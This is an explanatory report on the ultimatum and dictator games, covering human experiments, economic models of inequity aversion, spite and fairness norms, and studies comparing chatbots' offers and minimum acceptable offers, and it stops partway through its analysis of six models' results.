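# Chatbots and fairness in the ultimatum game: norms or learned stated preferences

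## The ultimatum game and how people play it

The ultimatum game is a bargaining experiment for two players. The proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and the responder accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, each player takes the share the proposer named. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. The game has only one round, and the players cannot haggle. Economists and psychologists have published thousands of experiments with the game and its variants since 1982, largely because people do not play it the way someone interested only in money would. Proposers tend to offer close to half, and responders turn down small shares that would have left them richer.

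In recent years researchers have had chatbots play the same game. Many chatbots propose equal or generous splits and justify them in terms of fairness, yet many would accept almost any offer as the responder. There are two main explanations. A chatbot may follow a fairness norm, a rule about fair division that governs its choices across situations, even when following it leaves the chatbot worse off. Or it may have only a learned stated preference, meaning that training has disposed it to give the answer people describe as fair, without any rule that governs its choices elsewhere. To tell these explanations apart, it helps to know what the game shows about people, and an offer near half is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems.

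### The payoff-maximizing prediction

Suppose the sum is $10 and the proposer must offer a whole number of dollars. If the proposer offers $3, the proposer gets $7 and the responder gets $3 if the responder accepts, and both get nothing otherwise. More generally, the proposer splits a sum *p* into a share *x* to keep and a share *y* to offer, where *x* + *y* = *p* and neither share is negative. The responder's answer *δ* is 1 for accepting and 0 for refusing, so the proposer earns *δx* and the responder earns *δy*. Since the shares always add up to *p*, money is wasted only when the responder refuses.

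Game theorists solve the game by backward induction, which means starting from the last move and working back to the first. The responder moves last, and a responder who cares only about money will accept any positive *y*, because rejecting it pays nothing. (If *y* is zero, the responder has no reason to prefer either answer.) The proposer can predict this. If the responder will accept $1 as surely as $5, offering $1 leaves the proposer with $9 instead of $5, so the proposer offers $1, or one cent if the rules allow cents. Payoff-maximizing play therefore means offering the least that the responder will accept, and accepting any positive amount.

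The argument assumes that both players care only about their own money and that the proposer is confident the responder does. A selfish proposer who doubts that the responder is selfish has a good reason to offer more.

The argument also depends on reasoning backward from the responder's choice. Game theory has a looser standard, the Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of plans such that neither player would gain by changing plan alone. Any division of the $10 can meet that standard. Suppose a responder plans to refuse anything under $4. The proposer's best reply is to offer exactly $4, and the responder then has no reason to change plan either. But a responder who cares only about money would not carry out the threat to refuse $3, because refusing would leave them with nothing. Backward induction rules out plans that rest on such threats. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years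 of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, conclude that equal offers are less of a problem for game theory than refusals are. An equal split is at least a Nash equilibrium between two selfish players, but refusing $3 means giving up money, which a selfish player would not do.

### What people offer and refuse

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reported the first ultimatum game experiment, in which players divided sums of between 4 and 10 German marks. In 21 games, the average offer was 37% of the sum and seven proposers offered exactly half, according to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*. One responder rejected 1.20 marks out of 4. A week later, when the players had some experience, the average offer was 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers. Proposers had moved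 somewhat closer to the payoff-maximizing prediction with experience, but responders had not.

Results from later experiments are mostly similar. Güth and Kocher report that average offers in the standard game are 40–50% of the sum, and that the equal split is the most common single offer. Responders almost always accept offers of that size. They accept less often as the offer shrinks, and the acceptance rate drops quickly toward zero for offers below 20%.

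The averages usually cited come from *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004), a meta-analysis that statistically pools 75 results from 37 papers, covering 25 countries. Proposers offered 40.4% on average, and responders refused 16.2% of offers. Average offers in individual experiments ranged from 26%, in a study in Peru, to 58%, and refusal rates ranged from zero to 40%. Offers did not differ significantly between regions of the world, but responders in Asia refused more often than responders in the United States facing comparable offers.

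A selfish proposer who knew how responders behave would also offer about 40%, so the offer alone cannot show whether the proposer was being fair or prudent. Most responders refuse offers of 20% or less, according to *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of this and related games. A proposer who offers $2 out of $10 keeps $8 if the responder accepts, so the offer beats a safe $5 from an equal split only if responders accept it more than five times in eight. They accept it less than half the time, so it earns the proposer under $4 on average. Güth and Kocher put the most profitable offer, given real refusal rates, at either an equal split or around 40%.

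Refusals are harder to explain by self-interest, because refusing an offer in a single game against a stranger costs the responder money and brings no later benefit. Güth and Kocher also reject confusion as the explanation, since responders refuse substantial but unequal offers far too often. A refusal alone is not enough to tell whether the responder acted from inequity aversion (a dislike of unequal payoffs) or spite (a willingness to pay to lower another's payoff for its own sake).

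People sometimes treat unequal splits as fair. In most experiments, neither player has done anything to earn the money. But when Güth and Tietz auctioned the two roles in the 1980s, players paid about twice as much to be proposer as to be responder. Hardly anyone then split the sum equally, and offers clustered around a third. Other experimenters gave the proposer's role to whoever scored better on a quiz, which also made equal splits less common. Any fairness norm that people follow therefore depends on how the players got their roles.

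### Does more money change the result?

One objection is that the sums are small. Half of the experiments in the meta-analysis that reported a dollar value used $10 or less, and refusing $1 to make a point costs little.

Raising the stakes changes behavior less than one might expect. Oosterbeek and colleagues measured each sum against the country's income per head. Going from the smallest sum in their data to the largest, almost 18% of a year's income per head, lowered the average offer by less than six percentage points. Responders refused less often when more money was at stake, but the total sum had to grow by nearly half to reduce refusals as much as one extra percentage point in the share offered. Responders evidently cared a lot about their share, not just the amount.

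Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, raised the stakes much further. They ran the game in villages in northeast India, where wages were low enough that a research budget could cover very large stakes. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), who later gave chatbots the same task in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, describe a design with 916 participants and four stakes, ranging from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or roughly $0.41 to $410 at the time. At local wages, the smallest stake was worth an hour and a half of work and the largest was worth 1,600 hours, close to a year's income.

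Proposers rarely make low offers, so responders rarely get the chance to refuse one. Andersen and colleagues therefore worded the instructions to nudge proposers toward low offers at every stake size.

As the stakes rose, proposers offered a smaller share but more rupees, and responders became less likely to refuse a given share. At the top stake, only one of 24 responders refused. At the next stake down, worth about a month's income, responders still refused more than a quarter of the offers, according to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a blog summary of the experiment. So most people do stop refusing, but only when it would cost them a very large amount of money.

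The most striking number comes from only twenty-four responders, and Larney and colleagues argued in 2019 that the whole sample was too small to establish a general pattern. The low offers in these villages are also not comparable with the usual 40%, because of the nudge in the instructions. The experiment is much more informative about how behavior changes with the stakes than about how generous the villagers were.

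### Taking away the power to refuse

A proposer's offer may reflect both generosity and fear of refusal. The dictator game removes the fear by having one player divide the same sum while the other cannot refuse. A payoff-maximizing dictator would keep everything, so anything the dictator gives away must come from some motive other than avoiding refusal.

In 1994, Forsythe and colleagues tested what they called the "fairness hypothesis", the idea that proposers make large offers because they want to be fair. They compared offers in the ultimatum game with gifts in the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse. Suppose someone offers $5 out of $10 in the ultimatum game. If the same person also gives $5 as dictator, fear of refusal isn't needed to explain the offer. If they give nothing as dictator, fear of refusal explains all of it. If they give $3, they seem to have had both motives.

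People have both motives. Dictators give a little over a quarter of the sum on average, compared with about 40% in the ultimatum game, and roughly a third of them keep everything. This suggests that more than half of the typical ultimatum offer remains when the threat of rejection is removed, and that the rest is prudence. The comparison is crude because the two averages come from different sets of experiments, and because the dictator average combines people who give nothing with people who give half.

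Polachek and colleagues use the same comparison to test strategic reasoning. A proposer who understands that the other player can refuse should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game. Giving more in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse, is hard to explain by either generosity or fear, and may mean that the player has not understood how the two games differ.

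### Two ways to question a responder

Experimenters can show the responder an actual offer and ask for a yes or no. Or they can ask in advance for a minimum acceptable offer, the smallest share the responder would accept, and apply that minimum to whatever the proposer offers. The second approach is a form of what economists call the strategy method, in which the responder commits to a complete plan before seeing the offer.

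Asking responders for the minimum they would accept yields more information than having them answer a real offer. Most proposers offer close to half, so a responder who only answers real offers will usually accept, and the experimenter learns little about the lowest offer that person would take. But using a single minimum assumes the responder would accept every higher offer. Most people fit that pattern, though Güth and Kocher note that experiments repeatedly find a few who refuse offers of more than half. A longer version avoids this assumption by asking for an answer to every possible offer.

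The choice of method also affects the answers. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that, after allowing for the size of the offers, refusal rates were about 13 percentage points higher in studies that asked responders for the minimum they would accept. That is a very large difference, given that the average refusal rate was only 16%. Güth and Tietz suggest that having to name a minimum makes people think harder about fairness.

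The distinction between naming a minimum and answering a particular offer matters even more for chatbots. A named minimum is close to a stated preference, which is what an agent says it values or would choose. An answer to a particular offer is closer to a revealed preference, which is what an agent's choices imply it values. The gap is narrow for people in a laboratory because the minimum they name determines what they are paid, but a chatbot usually has no payment to lose.

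### How a chatbot becomes a player

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers first train it on a vast amount of mostly human writing, which includes many discussions of fairness and of this game. People then rate its answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, suspect that this second stage makes some models so polite that they give away more than half.

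To test a chatbot, researchers put the rules into a prompt, the text the model receives, and ask for a split or for a reply to an offer. Araujo and Uhlig ran each version of their prompt 50 times, starting afresh each time so no answer could influence the next. Polachek and colleagues used 150 runs. Repeated runs show how consistent one model's answers are, so 50 runs are not equivalent to testing 50 people. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) let two models bargain for up to five rounds, so a refusal no longer ends the game. Chatbot studies also usually involve no real money, whereas Oosterbeek and colleagues excluded human studies with imaginary stakes, so their 40% figure describes people who were playing for cash.

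## Why players share or refuse, and what each motive predicts

Economists have several explanations for why people share money or turn it down, and two more apply mainly to chatbots. Nearly all of them can account for an offer near half, but they make different predictions about what the same player would do as responder, as dictator, or in a game with the same payoffs and different wording.

### Self-interest and a guess about refusal

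A proposer who cares only about money still has to guess which offers the responder will accept. Suppose the sum is $10 and the proposer thinks the chance of acceptance is twice the share offered, so 20% for $1, 60% for $3 and 100% for $5. Offering $1 then earns the proposer $1.80 on average, $3 earns $4.20, $4 earns $4.80 and $5 earns $5, so even a proposer who doesn't care about the responder would offer half.

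A player who cares only about their own money would accept one cent as responder and keep all $10 as dictator. Their offers should fall to almost nothing if they learn that the responder will accept any amount.

### Inequity aversion

The standard model of inequity aversion comes from two economists, Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. With two players, each player's utility is

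*U* = own payoff − *a* × (amount behind) − *b* × (amount ahead)

where a player who is ahead is zero dollars behind, and the reverse. The parameter *a* measures envy, the cost to the player of each dollar by which they trail. The parameter *b* measures guilt, the cost of each dollar by which they lead. A selfish player has zero for both.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that guilt is at least zero, less than one, and never greater than envy. A guilt of 0.5 makes a player who is ahead indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it over, because handing it over closes the gap by two dollars. A guilt of 1 would make someone willing to throw away a dollar just to be less far ahead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. They set no upper limit on envy. A player with an envy of 4 who is behind would give up a dollar to cost the other player $1.25, and they think some people would do this.

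To find out when a responder refuses, let the sum be 1 and the offer be a share *s* below half. If the responder accepts, they get *s* and the proposer gets 1 − *s*, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2*s*. Refusing leaves both with nothing, which is equal and has a utility of zero. The responder therefore accepts when

*s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*) ≥ 0, which rearranges to *s* ≥ *a*/(1 + 2*a*).

A responder with an envy of 1/3 has a minimum acceptable offer of 20%, and one with an envy of 0.75 has a minimum of 30%. The minimum rises toward 50% as envy grows but never reaches it. The responder accepts any offer of 50% or more, because guilt below 1 never outweighs the money.

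A dictator who gives away a share *s* of up to half keeps 1 − *s* and is ahead by 1 − 2*s*. The dictator's utility is

(1 − *s*) − *b*(1 − 2*s*) = (1 − *b*) + (2*b* − 1)*s*.

Utility rises with *s* if *b* exceeds 0.5, so the dictator gives half. If *b* is below 0.5, utility falls with *s* and the dictator gives nothing. Giving more than half is always worse for the dictator than giving half, because it costs money and leaves the dictator with less than the other player.

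This all-or-nothing prediction is wrong for the many people who give something in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge this and suggest that for some people guilt is not proportional to the gap.

Offers in the ultimatum game reveal very little about a proposer's guilt. Suppose a proposer knows that the responder has an envy of 1/3 and will refuse anything under 20%. A proposer with no guilt offers 20%, and so does one with a guilt of 0.4, who feels bad about being ahead but still prefers the money. A proposer offers half only if their guilt is above 0.5.

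The proposer usually doesn't know the responder's minimum, and a high offer, even one of half, is then compatible with any amount of guilt, including none. The selfish proposer in the earlier example offered $5 out of $10 purely from fear of refusal, and adding any amount of guilt would leave that offer unchanged. An offer well below half does rule out strong guilt, but ultimatum offers alone are still of little use for estimating a chatbot's guilt.

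The same preferences can also look selfish in another game. Fehr and Schmidt discuss a version where several responders compete to accept one proposer's offer. In the only experiment they had, 71% of responders in the fifth and final round were prepared to accept zero, and the average offer fell to 15%. The responders may have been just as envious as in the two-player game, but a responder who refuses cannot prevent an unequal outcome if somebody else accepts.

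### Spite and envy

A spiteful player puts a negative weight on the other player's payoff, whoever is ahead. If the weight is −0.25, the player's utility is their own payoff minus a quarter of the other's. Accepting a share *s* is worth *s* − 0.25(1 − *s*), or 1.25*s* − 0.25, which is negative when *s* is below 0.2. This player therefore refuses anything under 20%, as does the player with an envy of 1/3.

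The agreement goes well beyond that one threshold. When the envious player is behind, their utility is

own − (1/3)(other − own) = (4/3)(own − 0.25 × other).

Multiplying a utility by a positive constant doesn't change any choices, so the envious player and the spiteful player choose the same way between outcomes that leave them level or behind. Each would give up $1 if doing so cost their opponent more than $4. Their responses to low offers therefore can't show which player is envious and which is spiteful, however many offers they receive.

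To distinguish spite from inequity aversion, experimenters need a choice where harming the other player creates inequality instead of reducing it. Suppose the proposer offers $5 out of $10, the responder accepts, and the experimenter then lets the responder pay $1 to destroy the proposer's $5. A spiteful player who subtracts a quarter of the proposer's money from the value of their own would pay, because doing nothing is worth 5 − 1.25 = 3.75 and paying is worth 4 − 0 = 4. An inequity-averse player would never pay, because doing nothing is worth 5 and paying is worth at most 4, less any guilt about being ahead.

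The result of such a test depends on the price of doing harm. If $1 destroyed only $3 of the proposer's money, paying would leave the spiteful player with a utility of 3.5, so the player would decline. Declining is therefore weak evidence against spite when harm is expensive.

The dictator game is less useful for telling spite from inequity aversion, because a spiteful dictator keeps everything and so does an inequity-averse dictator whose guilt parameter is below 0.5. Giving half does rule out this kind of spite. Fehr and Schmidt believe that some people enjoy being ahead, but leave them out of their model because such people have almost no effect on outcomes in the games it covers.

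Authors also use the word "spite" differently. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, conclude that spite drives refusals in the ultimatum game, but in a footnote they equate spite with an aversion to being behind, which this report calls envy. Their framework includes unconditional ill will as a special case, where guilt is negative and equal in size to envy. The player with a weight of −0.25, for example, has an envy of 1/3 and a guilt of −1/3.

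Their theory combines these preferences with a form of moral reasoning in which the player asks, "What would I earn if the other player used my strategy?" The player gives weight *k* to the answer and 1 − *k* to the money they actually expect. A player who would refuse their own offer would earn nothing against a copy of themselves, so this reasoning discourages refusing offers as good as one's own.

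Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe prove that a player whose weight on moral reasoning, *k*, is below 1 refuses positive offers if and only if they have some envy, *a*. Moral reasoning alone does not lead to refusals, but it amplifies the effect of envy. If players value money in proportion to its amount and offer at least the minimum they would accept, that minimum is *a*/(1 − *k* + 2*a*) of the total. When *a* is 1/3 and *k* is zero, the minimum is the familiar 20%. Raising *k* to 0.5 lifts it to about 29%, because the player cares less about the money lost by refusing.

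The two authors acknowledge that their proof depends on a narrow idea of morality. Their moral player considers only what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The model leaves out rules such as "turn down insulting offers", so the proof cannot exclude them as a reason for refusals.

They also fitted the model to the choices of 96 people in an earlier experiment, and found three types:

- A group of 38% had an envy of 0.28 and a guilt of −0.30. The model predicts that they would give nothing as dictators but would still refuse some offers. Since the two numbers nearly cancel, this looks like unconditional ill will.
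- A group of 29% had an envy of 0.13 and a guilt of 0.22. They would give away nearly 40% and also refuse some offers.
- The remaining third would give about 10% and refuse nothing.

This supports the idea that people refuse for different reasons, but it poorly predicts how much they refuse. The predicted minimum acceptable offers are about 3% of the sum for the first group and 1.4% for the second, far below what other experimenters observe. The estimate of the second group's envy is less than two standard errors from zero, so this group may not be envious.

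A responder may care less about the payoffs than about what an offer reveals about the proposer. Rotemberg (2006), in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, assumes that people get angry with anyone who fails to show a minimal level of altruism. He argues that this explains the large number of even splits with more plausible parameters than Fehr and Schmidt need. One way to test for anger is to let a random draw pick the offer. A responder who refuses low offers out of anger should then accept $1 out of $10, because nobody chose it, whereas a responder with an envy parameter of 1/3 should refuse it however it was chosen.

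### A fairness norm

Envy, guilt and spite are all preferences about who gets what. A norm depends on beliefs about other people as well. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, gives exact conditions for a rule to be a social norm in a population. Enough people must know that the rule exists and applies to this type of situation. They must also prefer to follow it on condition that they hold two beliefs:

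- **Empirical expectation:** enough other people follow the rule in situations like this one.
- **Normative expectation:** enough other people think they ought to follow it. Some people also need to believe that others may punish or reward them.

Suppose the rule is to split money equally. A norm-follower splits $10 equally if they think others split equally and expect them to do the same. If they stop believing either, they no longer want to follow the rule. A dictator with a guilt of 0.6 would still give half, even among people who always keep everything. Changing what players believe about others can therefore help separate a norm from inequity aversion. But Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in a chapter on game-theoretic accounts of norms, point out that some theories of social preference can also make fairness depend on what others are likely to do. Beliefs about what others think one *ought*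 to do are more distinctive of a norm.

There is some evidence for this from the ultimatum game itself. In *Behaving as Expected*, Bicchieri and Chavez (2010) varied what players knew about the offers the proposer could make. Both fair behavior and opinions about what was fair depended on beliefs about what one ought to do in the situation.

Following a norm doesn't require conscious thought. Bicchieri treats preferences as dispositions, which may show only when something disturbs them. A person who habitually tells the truth may never have considered whether they would continue if everyone else lied. They can still have a conditional preference for honesty, and asking them the question may reveal it.

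People who have a norm don't always follow it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* entry, people's beliefs about what is right match their actions only if they prefer to conform when others do and believe that others will. Even then, people look for ways to avoid following the norm. Bicchieri and Chavez, in *Norm Manipulation, Norm Evasion*, found that players in a bargaining game picked whichever interpretation of fairness suited them, and some broke the norm when they could do so privately. Inconsistent behavior alone therefore doesn't prove that no norm exists.

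### Measuring a norm separately from behavior

If researchers infer a norm from fair offers, they can't use that norm to explain the same offers. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, avoid this circularity by asking one group to rate actions and another group to play. The raters score each possible action from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earn a bonus if one of their ratings, chosen at random, matches the most common answer, so they have a reason to report what they think others will say instead of their own opinion.

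The experiment used two versions of the dictator game. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and may give some away. In the other, both players start with $5 and the dictator may give or take. Both versions allow the same final divisions, but 199 raters judged those divisions differently depending on the version. On a scale from −1 to 1, a final split of $8 for the dictator and $2 for the other player scored −0.44 when the dictator had given $2 and −0.67 when the dictator had taken $3.

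Krupka and Weber assume that a player's utility is the value of the money plus a weight *g* times the action's rating. The two best options for a dictator who values money dollar for dollar and has a *g* of 2.9 compare as follows.

| Version | Keep or take everything | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Giving | 10 − 2.9 × 0.80 = 7.68 | 5 + 2.9 × 0.87 = 7.52 |
| Taking | 10 − 2.9 × 0.90 = 7.39 | 5 + 2.9 × 0.93 = 7.70 |

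The dictator keeps all $10 in the giving version and splits it equally in the taking version, even though the available payoffs and the dictator's concern for the norm are the same in both. Fehr and Schmidt's formula depends only on payoffs, so an inequity-averse dictator would choose the same division in both versions.

Krupka and Weber report that the ratings explain almost all of the differences in behavior across their own experiment and several published ones. People were willing to give up roughly $5 to act appropriately instead of inappropriately, a figure that was fairly constant across experiments. So a player who changes their choice when an experimenter rewords a game may still be following a norm faithfully. A change in choices with no corresponding change in the ratings would be evidence against a norm.

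Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, repeated the rating task with 751 Americans online and confirmed that people think taking is worse than giving. But about half of the people who had to match the most common answer misunderstood the task at first. Asking people for their own view of what was appropriate predicted dictators' choices better than asking them to match others' answers, though Huffman and colleagues warn that people may say what sounds good when the norm is controversial.

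A norm can also explain why dictators give amounts between nothing and half. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, describe a model in which breaking a norm reduces utility in proportion to the square of the shortfall. When the sum is 1 and the norm is to give half, a dictator who gives *s* has utility (1 − *s*) − *g*(0.5 − *s*)², where *g* is again the strength of their concern for the norm. The gift that maximizes utility is 0.5 − 1/(2*g*), or nothing if that is negative. When *g* is 2, the dictator gives a quarter, close to the human average.

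Niszczota and Antoniou used the Krupka-Weber method to test whether people apply the same norms to a chatbot acting on someone's behalf as they do to a person. Their two experiments had 2,658 participants in Britain and the United States. Participants judged a chatbot's divisions in the dictator game to be less appropriate than a person's, although the most common ratings were the same for both. They judged a chatbot's refusal of an offer to be no less appropriate than a person's. A chatbot that accepts every offer is therefore unlikely to be following a widely held norm that machines shouldn't refuse.

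### Giving the answer people call fair

A learned stated preference predicts equal splits in both the ultimatum game and the dictator game, because people call an equal split fair in both. Giving in the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse, can show that a chatbot's ultimatum offers don't depend on fear of refusal, but not whether a norm or a learned stated preference produced them.

The rating task has the same limitation. Raters earn their bonus by predicting what other people will say is appropriate, and a system trained on human writing could do this very well without following the norm itself. Good ratings from a chatbot would show that it can identify the norm, but researchers would still have to compare its ratings with its choices, preferably in separate conversations, to learn whether it follows the norm.

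Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, give a measurable definition of the gap between a chatbot's stated and revealed preferences. They ask the chatbot to choose between two principles in ten paraphrases of a general question, and treat its more frequent answer as its stated preference. Then they describe specific situations and treat the principle behind its more frequent choice as its revealed preference. A deviation occurs when the two principles differ. They also measure the change in how often the chatbot favors the principle it stated. If it endorses equal division in nine out of ten paraphrases but chooses it in six out of ten situations, the change is 0.3, even though its stated and revealed preferences are the same.

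For questions about equality and fairness, the average change was 0.20 for GPT-4.1 and 0.25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the smallest change for each model across the study's five categories. But the "revealed" preferences were also written answers to hypothetical questions, with nothing at stake, and at least one of the general questions asked what people prefer, not what the chatbot does. The numbers measure consistency between two kinds of answer, which is less than economists usually mean by revealed preference.

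In *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, Leng and Yuan (2023) tested eight models and found that mentions of fairness or altruism in the written reasoning made generous choices more likely, while mentions of self-interest made them less likely. The paper uses words like "fairness" as labels for statistical patterns that the models learned in training. A chatbot with only a learned stated preference could show the same link, since a passage about fairness naturally continues with a fair split, so reasoning that agrees with the choice doesn't establish that the chatbot follows a fairness norm.

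A chatbot may instead recognize the game from its training text and reproduce what people did in published experiments. People say half is fair but offer about 40% on average, so offering 40% and refusing an offer of 10% would suggest recall more than a learned stated preference. But a chatbot could also recall the payoff-maximizing solution, which textbooks print. A better test is to disguise the game so that it no longer resembles the published one and see whether the chatbot's choices change.

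Both of these explanations can fit opposite results. A chatbot that refuses a low offer may have learned that people call low offers unfair, and one that accepts may have learned that people like agreeable answers. To test the explanations, researchers need to say in advance which answer people would call fair, or which published result the chatbot would reproduce.

### People learn their norms too

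One could object that the contrast between a fairness norm and a learned stated preference is false, because people learn norms too. Bicchieri describes how newcomers to a country learn its unwritten prohibitions by trial and error. She also thinks people often follow norms automatically, through default rules that a familiar situation brings to mind. A chatbot that learned equal division from human writing and produces it whenever a prompt looks like a bargaining problem may not seem very different from these people.

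The objection is right that people learn norms from others. That doesn't make their commitment to those norms any less real, and the same should go for a chatbot. But someone who has a fairness norm applies it to new cases of the same kind and sometimes gives something up for it, while someone who has only learned what to say about fairness need not do either.

This reply works only if the test allows for how people behave. Norms apply to types of situation, and Bicchieri notes that the rules for allocating organs differ from those for allocating university places. A chatbot can therefore divide a gift equally and a wage by effort without failing the test. Its choices should change when the relevant expectations change, and stay the same when researchers alter something that people consider irrelevant, such as the order of the options.

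Testing whether a chatbot will make a sacrifice is harder, because it has no use for money and may lose nothing when a prompt says it gives up $5. Researchers can instead give it a competing goal, such as earning as much as possible over several games, after checking that this instruction changes its choices in other tasks. A learned stated preference is the simpler explanation if the chatbot stops dividing equally as soon as anything competes with that choice, but calling equal division "merely learned" explains very little if it persists across unfamiliar games and competing goals.

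The table lists what each explanation predicts. The predictions about rationales are the loosest because the theories of human motives don't require players to explain their choices.

| Explanation | Ultimatum offers | Minimum acceptable offer | Dictator giving | Reworded game, same payoffs | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest plus a belief about refusal | Whatever earns most given that belief, often 40–50% | Smallest positive amount | Nothing | Same, unless the belief about refusal changes | Risk of refusal |
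| Inequity aversion | Half if guilt exceeds 0.5, otherwise depends on likely refusals | *a*/(1 + 2*a*), always below half | Half if guilt exceeds 0.5, otherwise nothing | Same | Gap between the payoffs |
| Spite | No more than a selfish player with the same beliefs would offer | Above zero, 20% for a weight of −0.25 | Nothing | Same | Satisfaction at the other's loss |
| Fairness norm | Close to the norm if others seem to follow it and expect it | Above zero if the norm calls for refusing unfair offers | Close to the norm, depending on the strength of concern for it | Changes when people's ratings of the actions change | The rule and what others expect, in line with the choice |
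| Learned stated preference | Half, or whatever people call fair | May differ between a named minimum and answers to actual offers | Half, or whatever people call fair | May change even when people's ratings do not | Fairness, whether or not the choice is fair |
| Recall of published experiments | About 40–50%, or the textbook minimum | Close to published results, or the textbook minimum | About a quarter, or nothing as in the textbook solution | Changes when the game is no longer recognizable | Textbook terms and known findings |

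## What chatbots offer and accept when given no character

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), the first researchers to run the ultimatum game on language models, wanted to know how well the models could imitate people. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, they wrote scenarios in which, for example, Mr. Wagner has $10 and offers Ms. Huang $4. Each scenario stopped just before the recipient's decision, and the researchers measured how likely the model was to continue with "accept" or "reject". They tested every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10, using 10,000 pairs of names.

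The largest of the five OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, refused unfair offers about as often as people do. It almost always accepted $5 or more and rarely accepted $1 or less. The smaller models accepted at about the same rate whatever the offer, so their acceptance of low offers was not evidence of self-interest. The largest model's answers also depended on the players' names. Simulated men accepted $2 from a woman 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man 20% of the time.

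In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, Guo (2023) had pairs of GPT-4 players split $100 in each of five rounds. The prompt told each player to pretend to be a human who maximized payoffs and thought strategically, and added either "fairness concern" or "selfishness". Fair proposers offered about 40% and selfish ones about 30%. When the proposer was selfish, fair responders refused 18% of offers and selfish responders refused 5%. These responders lost less by refusing than they would have in a single round, because proposers raised their next offer by $4 to $8 on average after a refusal.

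Both studies assigned the model a character. A model that turns down $2 as Ms. Huang may only be predicting what she would do, so neither study shows how a chatbot plays without an assigned character.

### Six models with no assigned character

Araujo and Uhlig tested six models from five developers without giving them a character. The sums were $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. In half of the prompts the model played for itself, and in the other half it advised a person who was playing. The other player was either a person or another AI. That makes 16 versions of the proposer's task. The researchers began with 100 runs of each version and later settled on 50 because the answers varied so little.

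In separate conversations, each model was asked for the lowest share that it would accept, or that the person it was advising should accept. The table shows averages over all versions. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values set during training.

| Model | Average offer | Average minimum acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
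| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

All six models offered more, on average, than they said they would accept. The difference ranged from about 7 percentage points for GPT-5 mini to 34 for Llama 3.3.

Araujo and Uhlig describe three patterns in the answers. The first is close to payoff-maximizing play, with tiny offers and tiny minimum acceptable offers, and GPT-5 mini comes nearest to it. The second resembles human play, with offers at or somewhat below half and refusals of low offers. In the third, which they call altruistic, the proposer gives away more than half. The same model can show different patterns in different versions of the game.

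The third pattern is the hardest to explain as fairness. Neither guilt, as Fehr and Schmidt define it, nor a rule of equal division leads a proposer to offer more than half. Fear of refusal gives little reason to do so either, because people almost always accept an equal split. In a revised abstract, Araujo and Uhlig nevertheless attribute these offers to concern about acceptance. An average offer of 68% is therefore no stronger evidence of a fairness norm than an average of 50%, and may be weaker.

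### Who is playing, and for how much

The averages hide very large differences between versions. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that Llama 3.3 gives away about 92% of $10 when it plays for itself and about 20% when it advises a person. These estimates come from a regression that assumes advising has the same effect whoever the responder is. Their more detailed regressions drop this assumption, and the coefficients imply the following average offers across the stakes.

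| Model | For itself, to an AI | For itself, to a person | Advising a person, to an AI | Advising a person, to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7% | 18% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28% | 20% | 43% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 30% | 50% | 10% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 73% | 3% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 67% | 62% | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50% | 83% | 75% | 63% |

Llama 3.3's offers were a mix of nearly everything and nearly nothing. Their overall average, 44%, looks human, but none of the model's four averages is near it.

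DeepSeek offered people about half, whether it was playing for itself or advising someone, and told people facing an AI to offer only 10%. This looks much more like strategy, because a proposer who expected people to refuse low offers and machines to accept them would do something similar. But a model would also do something similar if it had learned that people deserve half and machines don't.

Fear of refusal can't so easily explain the offers made by Llama 3.3 and GPT-5 mini. A human responder should be no more likely to refuse an offer when the money belongs to the model than when it belongs to the model's client. Yet Llama 3.3 offered people 73% of its own money and 18% of a client's, and GPT-5 mini offered 18% and 4%. Either these models predict different reactions from the same responder, or they treat their own money as worth less. A fairness norm could perhaps allow for this difference,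 since an adviser has a duty to the client, but a rule of equal division gives no reason to offer a stranger 73%.

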